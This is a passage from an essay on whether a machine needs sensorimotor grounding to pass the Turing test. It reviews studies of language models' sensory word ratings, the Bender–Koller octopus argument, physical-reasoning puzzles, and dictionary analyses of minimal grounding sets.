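The lower figures are less poor than they seem, because people also disagree with each other. When Marjieh and colleagues split their human listeners into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at 0.90 for pitch but only 0.46 for consonants, so GPT-4 did about as well as could be expected on both. It could not have memorised the answers, because the researchers had collected both sets of ratings themselves. GPT-3's ratings even reflected the similarity between notes an octave apart, which sound more alike than many notes that are closer in pitch.

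However, the three highest correlations are all for qualities that have a numerical scale. A model might do well on loudness partly by comparing how close the numbers are. It can't do this for the taste of quinine or the sound of an oboe, where the agreement was only moderate.

A larger study, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), tested words instead of stimuli. It used 4,442 English words that people had already rated for two published collections, one with 829 raters and the other with 3,500. Seven of the rating scales measure qualities with no direct connection to a particular sense or movement, such as how good or bad, how exciting or how easy to imagine a thing is. Six measure how strongly people experience the thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body.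 Another five measure how much they experience it by acting with the hands and arms, the feet and legs, the mouth and throat, the torso, or the rest of the head.

The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, except that they asked how far human beings experience a thing by sensing or moving. When asked about their own experience, the models kept answering that they had no body. That answer would make a machine fail a Turing test, but a persona prompt like the ones Jones and Bergen used easily prevents it.

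The table gives some of the correlations with people's average ratings for the two OpenAI models. Most of them come from an earlier version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*

| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Easy or hard to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Actions of the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |
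| Median of the 7 other scales | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the 11 sensory and motor scales | 0.35 | 0.57 |

In the last two rows, "other" means the scales that are neither sensory nor motor. All four models matched people less closely on the sensory and motor scales than on the other scales.

Xu and colleagues also compared how models and people placed the words relative to one another. For instance, "pasta" and "roses" both have a strong smell, but pasta is closer to noodles once taste and appearance also count. The OpenAI models' agreement with individual people was about an eighth of a standard deviation lower on the senses than on the non-bodily scales, but nearly two standard deviations lower on movement. The Google models did badly on both the senses and movement.

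The researchers offer two explanations for the weakness on movement. People may rarely describe movements in writing, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body than knowledge of colour, which people can partly learn from language. Only the second explanation would support a strong form of the claim that a machine needs a robot's senses and movement to pass the test. If the first is right, more written descriptions of movement would help, and a machine could get them without limbs.

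### Whether images help

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales where people's ratings most closely followed their ratings for sight, as would be expected if images were the reason for the improvement. The closeness of a scale to sight accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across the eighteen scales, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Performance on touch, which people's ratings link with sight, improved along with performance on sight. This suggests that some experience of one sense might make up for the lack of another.

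But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways that OpenAI has not made public, and GPT-3.5 had a lot of room to improve on the scales closest to vision. Two other results make the images look less important. In Marjieh and colleagues' study, GPT-4's advantage over the older models was no greater for colour than for pitch or taste. Xu and colleagues themselves report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model from late 2024, did about as well as GPT-4.

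Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, asked four OpenAI models to rate how strongly 3,611 words relate to each of six senses. GPT-4o, which can handle sound and video as well as images, matched people's ratings no better than GPT-4 did. Both models came close to people's ratings overall, but they tended to link words to too many senses at once and to rely on loose associations.

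A model can accept images and still be very poor at rating how strongly words relate to sight. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. Its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, slightly worse than guessing.

Wu and colleagues then trained the model further on people's ratings of about 2,400 English words and tested it on other words. The correlation between the model's arrangement of the test words and people's, based on all eleven sensory and motor scales, rose from 0.19 to 0.72. When they trained the model on Dutch ratings instead, the correlation for the English words rose to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's ratings for movement improved too.

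A few thousand ratings from people with bodies closed much of the gap, and the model needed no body of its own to use them. The improvement was narrow, though. Training the model on sensory questions and answers instead of ratings barely improved its ratings, and on five of the eleven scales they were no better than before. A model that has learned to rate "thunder" correctly may not have learned anything that would help it talk about a storm.

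### Ratings and free answers

People seldom give ratings in conversation. If a friend asks what you associate with "adventure", you can mention a mountain, a feeling or another word. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared rating tasks with this kind of free association on 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its results are much closer to the current state of the art than those of Xu and colleagues.

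The rating task used 751 nouns and fourteen scales, including scales for the senses, movement, emotion, morality and time. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an expected correlation of about 0.87 between two groups of people. Larger models did better but were still weak on the senses.

In the free task, researchers gave the models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each. They sorted the answers into four kinds: sensation and movement, emotions and other inner states, social matters, and purely verbal associations. For each kind, they checked whether a model used it for the same words that people did. No model had an average correlation above 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. A second experiment with different words and categories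 gave a similar result, 0.37 against 0.92. Bigger models were not reliably better, and models that accept images did not close the gap.

Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models can recover what people associate with a word when a question points them to it, but don't bring it up in the same way without such a question. French expected this sort of difference, but it is less clearly the one he expected a body to remove. The models mentioned sensation and movement about as often as people did, though for different words. They mainly left out emotion and inner states, and they included too many verbal associations.

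Part of the difference also comes from the training companies use to turn a language model into an assistant. Models that had not yet had this training were moderately more like people, though they needed examples to follow the task, which may have affected their answers. Neither kind of model had a body, so if this training can make a model's associations less human, some of the gap is a matter of manner, like the stiffness that Jones and Bergen corrected with a paragraph of instructions.

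### Would the gap show in a conversation?

These correlations all compare a model with an average over many people, but a judge in a Turing test faces one person and one machine. Individual people also differ from the average, and French's rule for choosing between the candidates doesn't account for how much. Suppose people's answers to a question about smells typically fall 2 points from the average on his ten-point scale, and the machine's answers fall only 1 point from it. Over a long list of questions, the machine will be closer to the human profile than the person is, and a judge who follows French's rule will mistake the machine for the human almost every time.

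By the same reasoning, a model's ratings must correlate with the average as strongly as a person's do for it to resemble a person as much as another person does. If two people's ratings of the same words typically have a correlation of *r*, and their differences from the average are unrelated, each person's correlation with the average is √*r*. If *r* is 0.4, for example, the model needs a correlation of about 0.63. In 2023, GPT-4 exceeded that figure for sight but fell short of it for the feet and legs.

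Xu and colleagues made this comparison directly by checking whether a model's ratings agreed with one person's less closely than another person's did. They found no sign that GPT-4's ratings agreed less closely on the seven non-bodily scales, on four of the six senses, or on two of the five parts of the body. In their 2023 version, the four senses were sight, touch, taste and internal sensation. GPT-4 did worst by far on hearing. None of the other three models, including Gemini, which had learned from images, reached a person's level on any sense or part of the body.

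So even in 2023, one model could have answered many questions of this kind without standing out from people. Free answers may reveal more, but the figures of 0.97 and 0.92 in the study of abstract nouns measure how well groups agree. One person listing four associations for "justice" would match the group much less closely, and might list only other words.

A judge can do better than French's rule if she knows which way the machine tends to err, which she could learn by testing the same model beforehand, as French and Labiouse suggested. In the example above, the machine's makers might add random variation to its answers so that they stray from the average by 2 points, as people's do, but its own 1-point errors would remain. If the judge knows the direction of those errors on each question, and people's deviations on different questions are independent, she can pick out the machine about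 65 per cent of the time with one question, about 88 per cent with ten, and more than 99 per cent with fifty.

Jones and Bergen's interrogators had no prepared list of such questions, and asking about human experience was one of their least effective strategies. One would expect this if machines' answers do differ from people's, but much less than people's answers differ from one another. Friends who exchanged letters for a lifetime would have time for fifty questions about smells, but most would find such questions odd.

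Ratings of single words may also overstate or understate the mistakes a model would make in conversation. Many words are ambiguous on their own, so *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* provides human ratings of such words in context. The correlation between a model's ratings and people's can be the same whether the model makes many small mistakes or a few serious ones. If a model rated thunder slightly too high for touch, nobody would be surprised, but if it rated thunder highest for taste, a single sentence would show a judge that it was a machine.

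For the machine's mistakes to support the claim that a body is necessary, they must also come from its lack of one. None of these studies included a model that had learned by controlling a robot, so they don't show whether a body would have helped. Some of French's questions, such as those about Coca-Cola and wet towels, concern sensation, while the one about "Flugly" as a film star's name has more to do with sounds, films and fashion. To look for the cause of the mistakes, a judge could write new questions of both kinds, equally obscure and equally easy for people, and give them to a current model and a few hundred people. If the model did worse than most people on the sensation questions but not on the name questions, that would be evidence for French's original claim. If it did equally badly on both, the cause would be something other than its lack of a body.

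## Physical situations that no text has described

A judge who wants to catch a machine without a body can make up a physical situation and ask what would happen next, or what she should do about it. Almost anything she makes up will be new. Suppose there are 10,000 everyday objects, and each question puts one object on top of a second, next to a third and underneath a fourth. That allows about 10<sup>16</sup> questions. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, so even if every token had described a different arrangement, the text would have covered fewer than one in six hundred of these arrangements.

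Harnad was right that nobody can list every physical situation in advance. It is harder to tell whether a machine can use the situations described in text to work out the ones that aren't.

### An octopus on the telegraph cable

The best-known argument that a machine trained only on text can't handle physical situations that no text has described comes from two linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see either island, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself, pretending to be B.

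Bender and Koller think O could probably manage small talk, which only has to be friendly and coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks how it went. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It may have noticed that B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!" and could send the same reply. A may accept this, but only because she reads a meaning into it. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say that O would fail the Turing test at this point if A survived long enough to notice.

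Bender and Koller's main thesis is about understanding. They argue that a system can't learn meaning, the link between words and what people use them to communicate about the world, from the form of language alone. But they also predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", whereas Searle supposed that his program would pass the verbal test. Their prediction is close to Harnad's necessity claim, and they cite his dictionary example in support. However, they require less than he does, because they accept that a system might learn meaning from text combined with photographs or records of people's interactions, and neither requires a robot.

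They also consider the objection that enough text might make up for the lack of anything else. They answer that people constantly find new things to say about a changing world, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This answer has the same gap as Harnad's argument, because a machine that generates replies by rule doesn't need to memorise them.

O also has much less to learn from than a language model. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) notes that the thought experiment sets no specific conditions on the two speakers. If A and B were engineers who had spent years discussing levers and knots, O might have something useful to say about a catapult. Bender and Koller let O listen for as long as it likes, but only to the same two people. A language model learns from the writing of millions, so it can combine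 what one writer says about rope with what another says about levers.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, compares O to the early astronomers, who could not touch or influence the lights in the sky but eventually worked out why they moved. Many theories fitted the observations, and a preference for simple ones helped astronomers choose. O could likewise look for the simplest world in which people would send the messages it intercepts. Guerzhoy asks his students how O might start from the tides, which it can observe, and whether numbers such as π could also be a starting point without any shared observation. He concludes only that nobody has given a clear reason why this is impossible. That seems right, though the astronomers had the advantage of knowing what a moving light was.

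### Bears, sums and stairs

Bender and Koller tried their examples on GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. When they typed that a bear was chasing them and they had only sticks, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a longer prompt in which a survivalist was about to give advice. In one continuation he recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, and in another, placing the sticks over one's head. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals". The completions included seven, six, ten and five, and one had no number. They argued that this sum was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

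That prediction was wrong almost as soon as they published it. In June 2020, a month before the conference where their paper appeared, OpenAI released GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2 and had also learned only from text. The blogger Gwern Branwen gave it Bender and Koller's prompts. According to Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), it got the arithmetic right and, with some extra prompting, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear.

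An oral history in Quanta Magazine (2025) records how much this surprised people in the field. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, asked GPT-3 logic questions to show his group that it was a party trick, but had to admit it was much more than that. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, estimated that about two-thirds of GPT-3's common-sense knowledge was good, whereas GPT-2's had been close to useless.

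*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) quotes a critic named Smith, who asked GPT-3 whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. It replied that there was nothing to worry about. He repeated the question three times, and it first asked whether he had a TV, then answered no, then yes. Answers like these would expose a machine within a week of correspondence, but GPT-3 is now six years old, and newer models may not make the same mistakes.

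Michael, then a doctoral student, defended Bender and Koller on the bear scenario. He argued that they had meant their scenarios as illustrations, not tests, and that GPT-3 could have roughly recalled the National Park Service's advice to hikers. A real friend, in his view, would deal with an unfamiliar situation and anticipate what A needs. Bender had made the same argument in an online discussion, writing that the point was what O's input lacks, not whether O could fool A.

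But Michael also thought GPT-2's failures proved less than Bender and Koller supposed. GPT-2 was trained to continue web pages plausibly, and a plausible web page may contain wrong arithmetic or foolish survival advice. A model can therefore give bad advice even when it has the knowledge to give good advice. Companies have since closed much of this gap between plausible text and helpful answers by training models to be helpful.

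In the same discussion, Koller kept to the prediction about behaviour, saying that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" a learner that had only form. Michael pointed out how weak this claim is. Koller predicted only that some test will eventually catch the machine, so a sceptic can treat every success as a sign that the test was too easy.

Neither Bender nor Koller has changed position. In the abstract of a lecture, *LLMs for language and reasoning*, Koller (2026) promises arguments that the way developers train language models cannot in principle lead to human-level understanding. Bender told TIME that anyone who expects a system to learn things that are not in its training data is "expecting magic". According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said in a lecture that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance".

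The remark about chance can't be literally true, since nobody adds long columns of figures correctly by luck. A better version of her point is that training rewards probable words, so true ones are a by-product. But the answers can still be reliably true, and a judge in a Turing test sees only how often they are right.

Guerzhoy thinks Bender and Koller were wrong about arithmetic because they overlooked how a preference for simple patterns can lead a learner to the rule behind the examples. He points to small neural networks that have learned to add. But arithmetic is an unusually favourable case, because a page of correct sums contains everything needed to work out how to add numerals. Much of what there is to know about bears would be missing from a page about them.

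### Newspapers and matchboxes

Twenty years before the octopus thought experiment, the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson tested people's knowledge of more everyday physical situations. They asked about affordances, the things an object allows a body to do with it. In one story, a man walking into a freezing wind without a scarf buys either a newspaper or a matchbox to cover his face, depending on the version. In another, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with either leaves or water.

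People could tell at once that the newspaper and the leaves would work and that the matchbox and the water would not, although probably few of them had read about anyone using a newspaper as a scarf. Glenberg and Robertson compared these judgements with latent semantic analysis, an older program that, like Turney's, judges words by which other words appear near them. It could not tell the workable versions from the unworkable ones, because newspapers and matchboxes are both rare in texts about scarves.

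Glenberg explained the human result with his Indexical Hypothesis, which *Affordance Extraction and Inference based on Semantic Role Labeling* (2018) summarises in three steps. A reader connects each word to a real object or to a stored perceptual impression of one, works out what actions the object allows, and then combines those actions according to the sentence's grammar. *Embodied Language Grounding with 3D Visual Feature Representations* (2019) applies this to the man in the wind, explaining that a newspaper is light enough to lift and large enough to cover a face, while a matchbox is too small.

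The 2018 paper then tries to recover affordances from text by recording which nouns people use in which roles with which verbs. One writer may mention covering a table with newspaper and another covering a face with a scarf. Both use the same verb, and from many such overlaps a program can guess that a newspaper might cover a face. To rule out the matchbox, the program would also have to learn something about size.

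Glenberg later worked with Cameron Jones, who went on to run the Turing tests with Bergen, to repeat the experiment on language models. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), a report on a workshop where they presented the work, gives the example of Alice, who uses either a map or a rock to fan the flames. The researchers checked whether each model gave the sensible version a higher probability. They tested Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa, both built to fill in missing words, and GPT-3. All three struggled. In the results published in 2022, only GPT-3 was sensitive to the difference, and it accounted for about a third of the effect on people's judgements.

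A third is low, but GPT-3 had never seen a map or a fire, and the older program had scored nothing. The measure may also have been unfair to GPT-3, because a sentence's likelihood depends on what people choose to write as well as on what is possible. Michael's example is that "pigs fly" may well be more common than "pigs walk", so a model that predicts text perfectly might rate the false one as more likely. It would be fairer to ask a conversational model directly whether a matchbox would keep the wind off.

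### An object on a moving table

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave an even simpler example in January 2022. He asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object will move with the table. LeCun believed that no text explains this, and said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it.

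Facts of this kind are a concern because writers leave out what their readers already know, a habit that Michael discusses as reporting bias. For example, they mention that a sheep is black far more often than that it is white. If text records mainly the exceptions, a machine that learns from it could form a very odd picture of what is normal.

LeCun chose a poor example, though. Physics textbooks have many problems about crates on accelerating trucks, and novels have described glasses sliding across ships' tables for centuries. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people tried the example on it, and it answered that the object would move with the table. The model behind it was the text-only GPT-3.5, so it couldn't have learned the answer from images. It probably didn't learn it from the interview either, because OpenAI said its training text ended in September 2021. However, the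 people who wrote its sample dialogues could have heard the interview.

One correct answer is weak evidence, since the object either moves or doesn't and a guess could be right. In 2023 LeCun proposed a harder puzzle in which seven gears form a ring, each meshing with its two neighbours, and someone turns one of them. Neighbouring gears must turn in opposite directions, which is impossible with an odd number in the ring, so nothing moves. One user got this answer from GPT-4 after telling it to think step by step and adding that LeCun doubted it could solve the puzzle.

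LeCun has kept his general view. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had from text. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, which builds what he calls world models. These learn, mainly from video and other sensory data, to predict how a situation will develop. He argues that machines will need them to plan and act sensibly.

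He may well be right about machines that act. But most of what a child sees is detail that, like the grip on a slipping glass, no one could describe in writing or check in a written reply. The factor of fifty is therefore little evidence of what a machine needs to pass the verbal test.

### Puzzles in plain text

Many tests of physical reasoning use pictures, and a model can fail them because it misreads the picture. SimpleBench avoids this by using only words. It has just over 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social sense. In one sample question, Beth drops ice cubes into a frying pan over several minutes while she fries an egg, and the task is to say how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The question includes enough numbers to look like an exercise in averages, but the answer is zero because the cubes have melted.

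The table gives some of the published scores. Each question has six options, so guessing would score about 17 per cent.

| Who answered | Learned from images? | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2024 | 18% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 2024 | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | January 2025 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | No | May 2025 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | June 2025 | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | November 2025 | 76% |
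| Nine people | – | 2024 | 84% |

The 2024 models did little better than guessing, which is consistent with Harnad's position. A year later the best model was eight percentage points behind the people, and models have improved since. At those error rates, a judge who only counted mistakes would need well over a hundred such questions to identify the machine with 95 per cent confidence. She could do it with fewer if people and machines made different kinds of mistakes. For example, a person who forgot that ice melts would see the error when somebody pointed it out, but a machine might insist that three ice cubes remained.

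SimpleBench uses deliberately misleading questions, and not all of them are about physical things. But ordinary questions can mislead models too. In February 2026, people began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many leading models recommended walking because it was so close, overlooking that the car had to get there as well. Others correctly recommended driving.

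Farkaš, Vavrečka and Wermter (2025), in *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?*, expect failures like these to persist. They argue that even models with cameras reason in words and have no nonverbal model of the world, whereas a person can picture a mattress turning on a staircase. They think this limits the models' intuitive physics and grasp of space. Yet the rise in the table came largely from models that work through a problem in words before answering, so reasoning in words has taken them further than one would expect from this argument. Farkaš and colleagues also accept that language models have passed the Turing test, which suggests that a judge can miss these limits in a short conversation.

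### Recall, rules and pictures

When a model answers a physical question correctly, its training text may have described the case, or the model may have applied a general rule it learned from text. A multimodal model may also have learned something useful from pictures.

Recall is the most likely explanation for the answer about the bear, since advice about bears is easy to find. It could also explain later successes on any question that a critic has made famous, because once Smith's question about the stairs is on the web, the next model can train on it. One can detect recall by changing a detail so that the familiar answer becomes wrong, as the car wash question does. Many pages advise people to walk short distances, and the models that said "walk" were probably following that advice. If asked, they could almost certainly have stated that a car wash needs a car, but they failed to bring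 it up, as with the word associations that Chlapanis and colleagues collected.

Recall can't help with situations that no text describes, but a rule can. Somebody who understands that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions can work out whether a ring of seven or seven hundred gears can turn, without having read about a ring of either size.

Bender and Koller describe one way in which text could teach such rules. They imagine a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub but has never seen a program run, and they say it couldn't work out what a program would do. But they concede that the code includes unit tests, short checks that pair an input with the expected output. A learner could in principle get the meaning of Java from these, although they think its developers would have to equip it to recognise them. Ordinary prose similarly pairs actions with their results, as in a story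 where someone leans on a wobbly table and the soup ends up on the floor.

Right answers alone can't prove that a model has learned a rule. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that successes and failures are both weak evidence of what a system has learned until researchers look inside it. In one experiment she describes, researchers edited a language model's internal record of a fact so that it placed the physicist Pierre Curie in medicine, and the model's predictions about his professional achievements changed to match. A model that had only stored sentences about Curie would not be expected to make that change. The experiment concerned a biography rather than a physical situation, but it shows that models trained on text can draw consequences from what they have stored.

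Training on pictures did not lift GPT-4o above LLaMa on SimpleBench, and DeepSeek-R1 gained ten points in four months without it. Pictures may still matter for the highest scores, since both models at the top of the table had learned from images. Testing this would require training two strong models that differed only in whether they learned from pictures. If the one with pictures scored higher, a machine might need pictures to converse like a person, but that would still be much less than T3 requires.

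Harnad would get more support from questions that people find easy but that neither prose nor pictures help answer. These are most likely to involve force and balance, which a camera can't record and writers seldom describe. A judge might ask which way you lean when you lift a suitcase you expected to be heavy and it turns out to be empty, or what your free hand does when a stuck drawer you're pulling suddenly gives way.

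## How many words must be tied to the world directly

Even if it is hard to answer a question about an empty suitcase without ever having lifted one, a machine would not need direct experience of everything it writes about. Most people who can talk about volcanoes have never stood near one. Harnad allows for this with indirect grounding, as when someone learns "zebra" from a description. He and several colleagues have treated dictionaries as graphs to try to work out how few words a learner would have to ground directly before descriptions could supply the rest.

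### Circular definitions

A dictionary can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow to each word from every word in its definition. Suppose a reader follows the arrows backwards from any word, going to a word in its definition, then to a word in that word's definition, and so on. Since the dictionary has a finite number of words and defines them all, the reader must eventually reach a word they have already passed. Every complete dictionary therefore contains circles of definitions, and a reader who knows none of the words in a circle cannot learn any of them by looking them up. Somebody has to teach the reader at least one of them another way, for example by pointing.

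Here is an invented dictionary of eight words. It has no entries for grammatical words such as "not" and "what", which here include "does" and "something" for simplicity. Harnad also leaves out grammatical words, because one can point to a cat but not to an "if".

| Word | Definition | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| eat | what one does with food | food |
| food | what an animal eats | animal, eat |
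| animal | something that eats | eat |
| big | not small | small |
| small | not big | big |
| horse | a big animal | big, animal |
| pony | a small horse | small, horse |
| hay | food for a horse | food, horse |

No definition uses "pony" or "hay", so you can delete both without making any other word harder to learn. Once they are gone, no remaining definition uses "horse", so you can delete that too. The five words that remain are the kernel. Each helps to define another, so you can't delete any of them. A reader who knows the kernel can learn the other three from their definitions.

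But the reader can start with fewer than five. "Eat" and "food" appear in each other's definitions, so the reader must already know one of them. The same is true of "big" and "small". These two circles share no words, so the minimum is two. A reader who knows "food" and "small" can learn "eat" from "food", "animal" from "eat", and "big" from "small", followed by "horse", "pony" and "hay". "Animal" and "big" would not work, because "eat" and "food" would still depend on each other. This dictionary has four minimal grounding sets, each containing "eat" or "food" and "big" or "small".

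The same reasoning applies to a dictionary of any size. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) proves that a set of words is enough to reach all the others exactly when it contains at least one word from every circle. Nobody can learn the words in a circle that the set misses. If the set includes a word from every circle, the remaining words form no circle, so at least one of them is defined entirely in known words. The reader learns that word and repeats the step with the rest. Mathematicians call a set that contains a word from every circle a feedback vertex set. A minimal grounding set is a minimum feedback vertex set, the smallest possible. Finding one in a large graph can be extremely slow, because no known method is fast in every case.

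### Four English dictionaries

Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, a group that includes Harnad, did the calculation for four English dictionaries.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Minimal grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (8.9%) | 373 (1.5%) |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (7.5%) | 452 (1.5%) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12.0%) | 1,396 (1.5%) |
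| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (11.5%) | 1,094 (1.3%) |

The kernel is about a tenth of each dictionary, and the minimal grounding set is between 1 and 2 per cent. The figures for the two large dictionaries are close to the minimum but may not be exact, even after several days of computing. Cambridge and Longman are learners' dictionaries, and their editors meant to define everything using a list of 2,000 common words. They did not keep to the list, but a reader could manage with fewer than 500 well-chosen words.

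Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues simplified a good deal to get these numbers. They used only the first meaning of each word for each part of speech, and they ignored grammar and word order, so "a dog that bites a man" and "a man that bites a dog" would count as the same definition in their graph. An earlier paper, *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013), put the minimal set at about half the kernel, compared with about 15 per cent in the later work.

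In *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025) tried to deal with multiple meanings by converting the definitions in eight dictionaries into a notation that numbers each sense of a word. For example, it distinguishes "admonish" meaning to warn from "admonish" meaning to scold. The new graphs contained fewer definitions but had larger kernels. For WordNet, the preliminary steps alone put 4,697 of roughly 52,000 concepts, or 9 per cent, into the minimal set. Many may be there only because the notation introduces concepts that the dictionary never defines. Still, the figure of 1 or 2 per cent clearly depends on how one builds the graph.

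It is also unclear whether people learn the words in a minimal set through their senses. About three-quarters of a typical kernel is a core, in which a chain of definitions leads from any word to any other. People learn core words younger than other words and use them more often, which Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues take as a sign that people learn them from experience. But core words are no more concrete than words outside the kernel, and less concrete than the rest of the kernel. If people learned core words mainly by having someone point at things, one would expect those words to be more concrete.

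Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues conclude that a person who knew one minimal set of words could learn the rest of the dictionary from definitions "in principle, though not necessarily in practice". They think it almost certain that nobody learns this way, since people keep learning from both experience and explanation all their lives. They insist only that some words must be learned directly first.

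If they are right, most of a machine's vocabulary would need no direct contact with the world. But learning even 1,000 categories well enough to recognise and handle their members would still be a lot of work for a robot.

However, the calculation concerns what a learner could connect to the world, and a machine can write well about things it cannot connect to anything. A printed dictionary has no grounded words, yet its definition of "food" is correct. A language model also has much more information than definitions provide, because it learns from how people use words in context, which Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues explicitly set aside. The size of a minimal grounding set therefore does not show that a machine needs any grounded words to pass T2.

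### Three labelled words

Louwerse (2026), in *Minimal symbol grounding through language statistics*, measured how far patterns of use can stretch a small amount of grounding. He looked at a single property of words, whether their tone is positive or negative, and measured uncertainty about it in bits:

H = −Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p

Here p is the probability of each possible answer, and the sum runs over the answers. If a word is as likely to be positive as negative, the uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If nine words in ten are positive, it falls to 0.47 bits, and if they all are, it is zero.

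Louwerse took a list of words that people had rated for tone and picked fifteen from the positive extreme, such as "vacation" and "joy", and fifteen from the negative extreme, such as "maggot" and "pain". He then chose a few of the thirty at random as his grounded words and revealed their tone. To guess the tone of the others, he used word embeddings, lists of 300 numbers that a program assigns so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Each remaining word took the tone of the grounded word with the most similar list. He also used two weaker cues, how common a word is and whether it begins with a nasal sound such as "m".

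With three words grounded and no other cues, the average uncertainty over all thirty words was 0.898 bits. This figure follows almost entirely from the 27 words still unknown, at just under 1 bit each. When Louwerse added the cues from language, the average fell to 0.418 bits.

When no words were grounded, the embeddings put "joy" near "delight" and "maggot" near "infection", but gave no indication of which group was pleasant. Once Louwerse supplied the words "positive" and "negative" as fixed points of comparison, the embeddings sorted 29 of the 30 words correctly. On this small list, then, the text supplied nearly all the structure, and grounding was needed only to identify the pleasant group.

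The effect was much weaker in a full list of 12,787 words. With the same fixed points, the embeddings sorted only about 67 per cent of words correctly, and the nasal cue was almost useless. Revealing a few words barely helped, and the cues added most when Louwerse had grounded about 15 per cent of the list, or roughly 1,900 words. This is partly because he divided the list at the middle rating, so two nearly neutral words could fall on opposite sides. He acknowledges that the thirty extreme words had made the task look too easy.

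He also calls the restriction to tone a major limitation. Tone is unusually easy to learn from text. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 matched people far better on how good or bad things are than on the senses and movement. Learning that "maggot" is negative does not teach a program how a maggot moves. "Grounding" a word in the simulation also only means giving the program a label taken from people's ratings, without the program seeing a maggot or feeling disgust.

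A machine may not need even the missing label to hold a conversation. Louwerse's embeddings reduce each word to a single list of numbers, which loses what particular sentences assert. A language model is trained on millions of sentences in which people try to avoid pain, so it can answer that pain is unpleasant even if no one has connected the word to a feeling.

### Senses first or words first

Harnad thinks the order of learning matters as well as the number of words. In *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, a written discussion with the chatbot, he considers a colleague's suggestion for grounding a language model after it has learned to talk. The colleague would give the chatbot a system that learns about the physical world from video, along with a robot's ability to reach and touch things. The chatbot could then learn what the essential words from the dictionary study refer to, and use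 what it already knows about how words relate to one another to ground the remaining words.

Harnad replies that a learner must be able to tell kinds of things apart before it can name them. It learns to do this by doing the right thing with each kind, such as eating edible mushrooms and leaving poisonous ones, so he argues that grounding is not a matter of associating words with things. He accepts that a language model could be a useful tutor once the learner has named enough categories to form a minimal grounding set. Before that, he writes, the model would be "as useless as a bible to a baby", and engineers might as well leave it out of the robot.

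This prediction matters for the version of the necessity claim that concerns how engineers must build the machine. If grounding has to start with the senses, a language model is a poor starting point. The version about latent control does not depend on the order in which a system acquired its abilities.

### Matching words to pictures without examples

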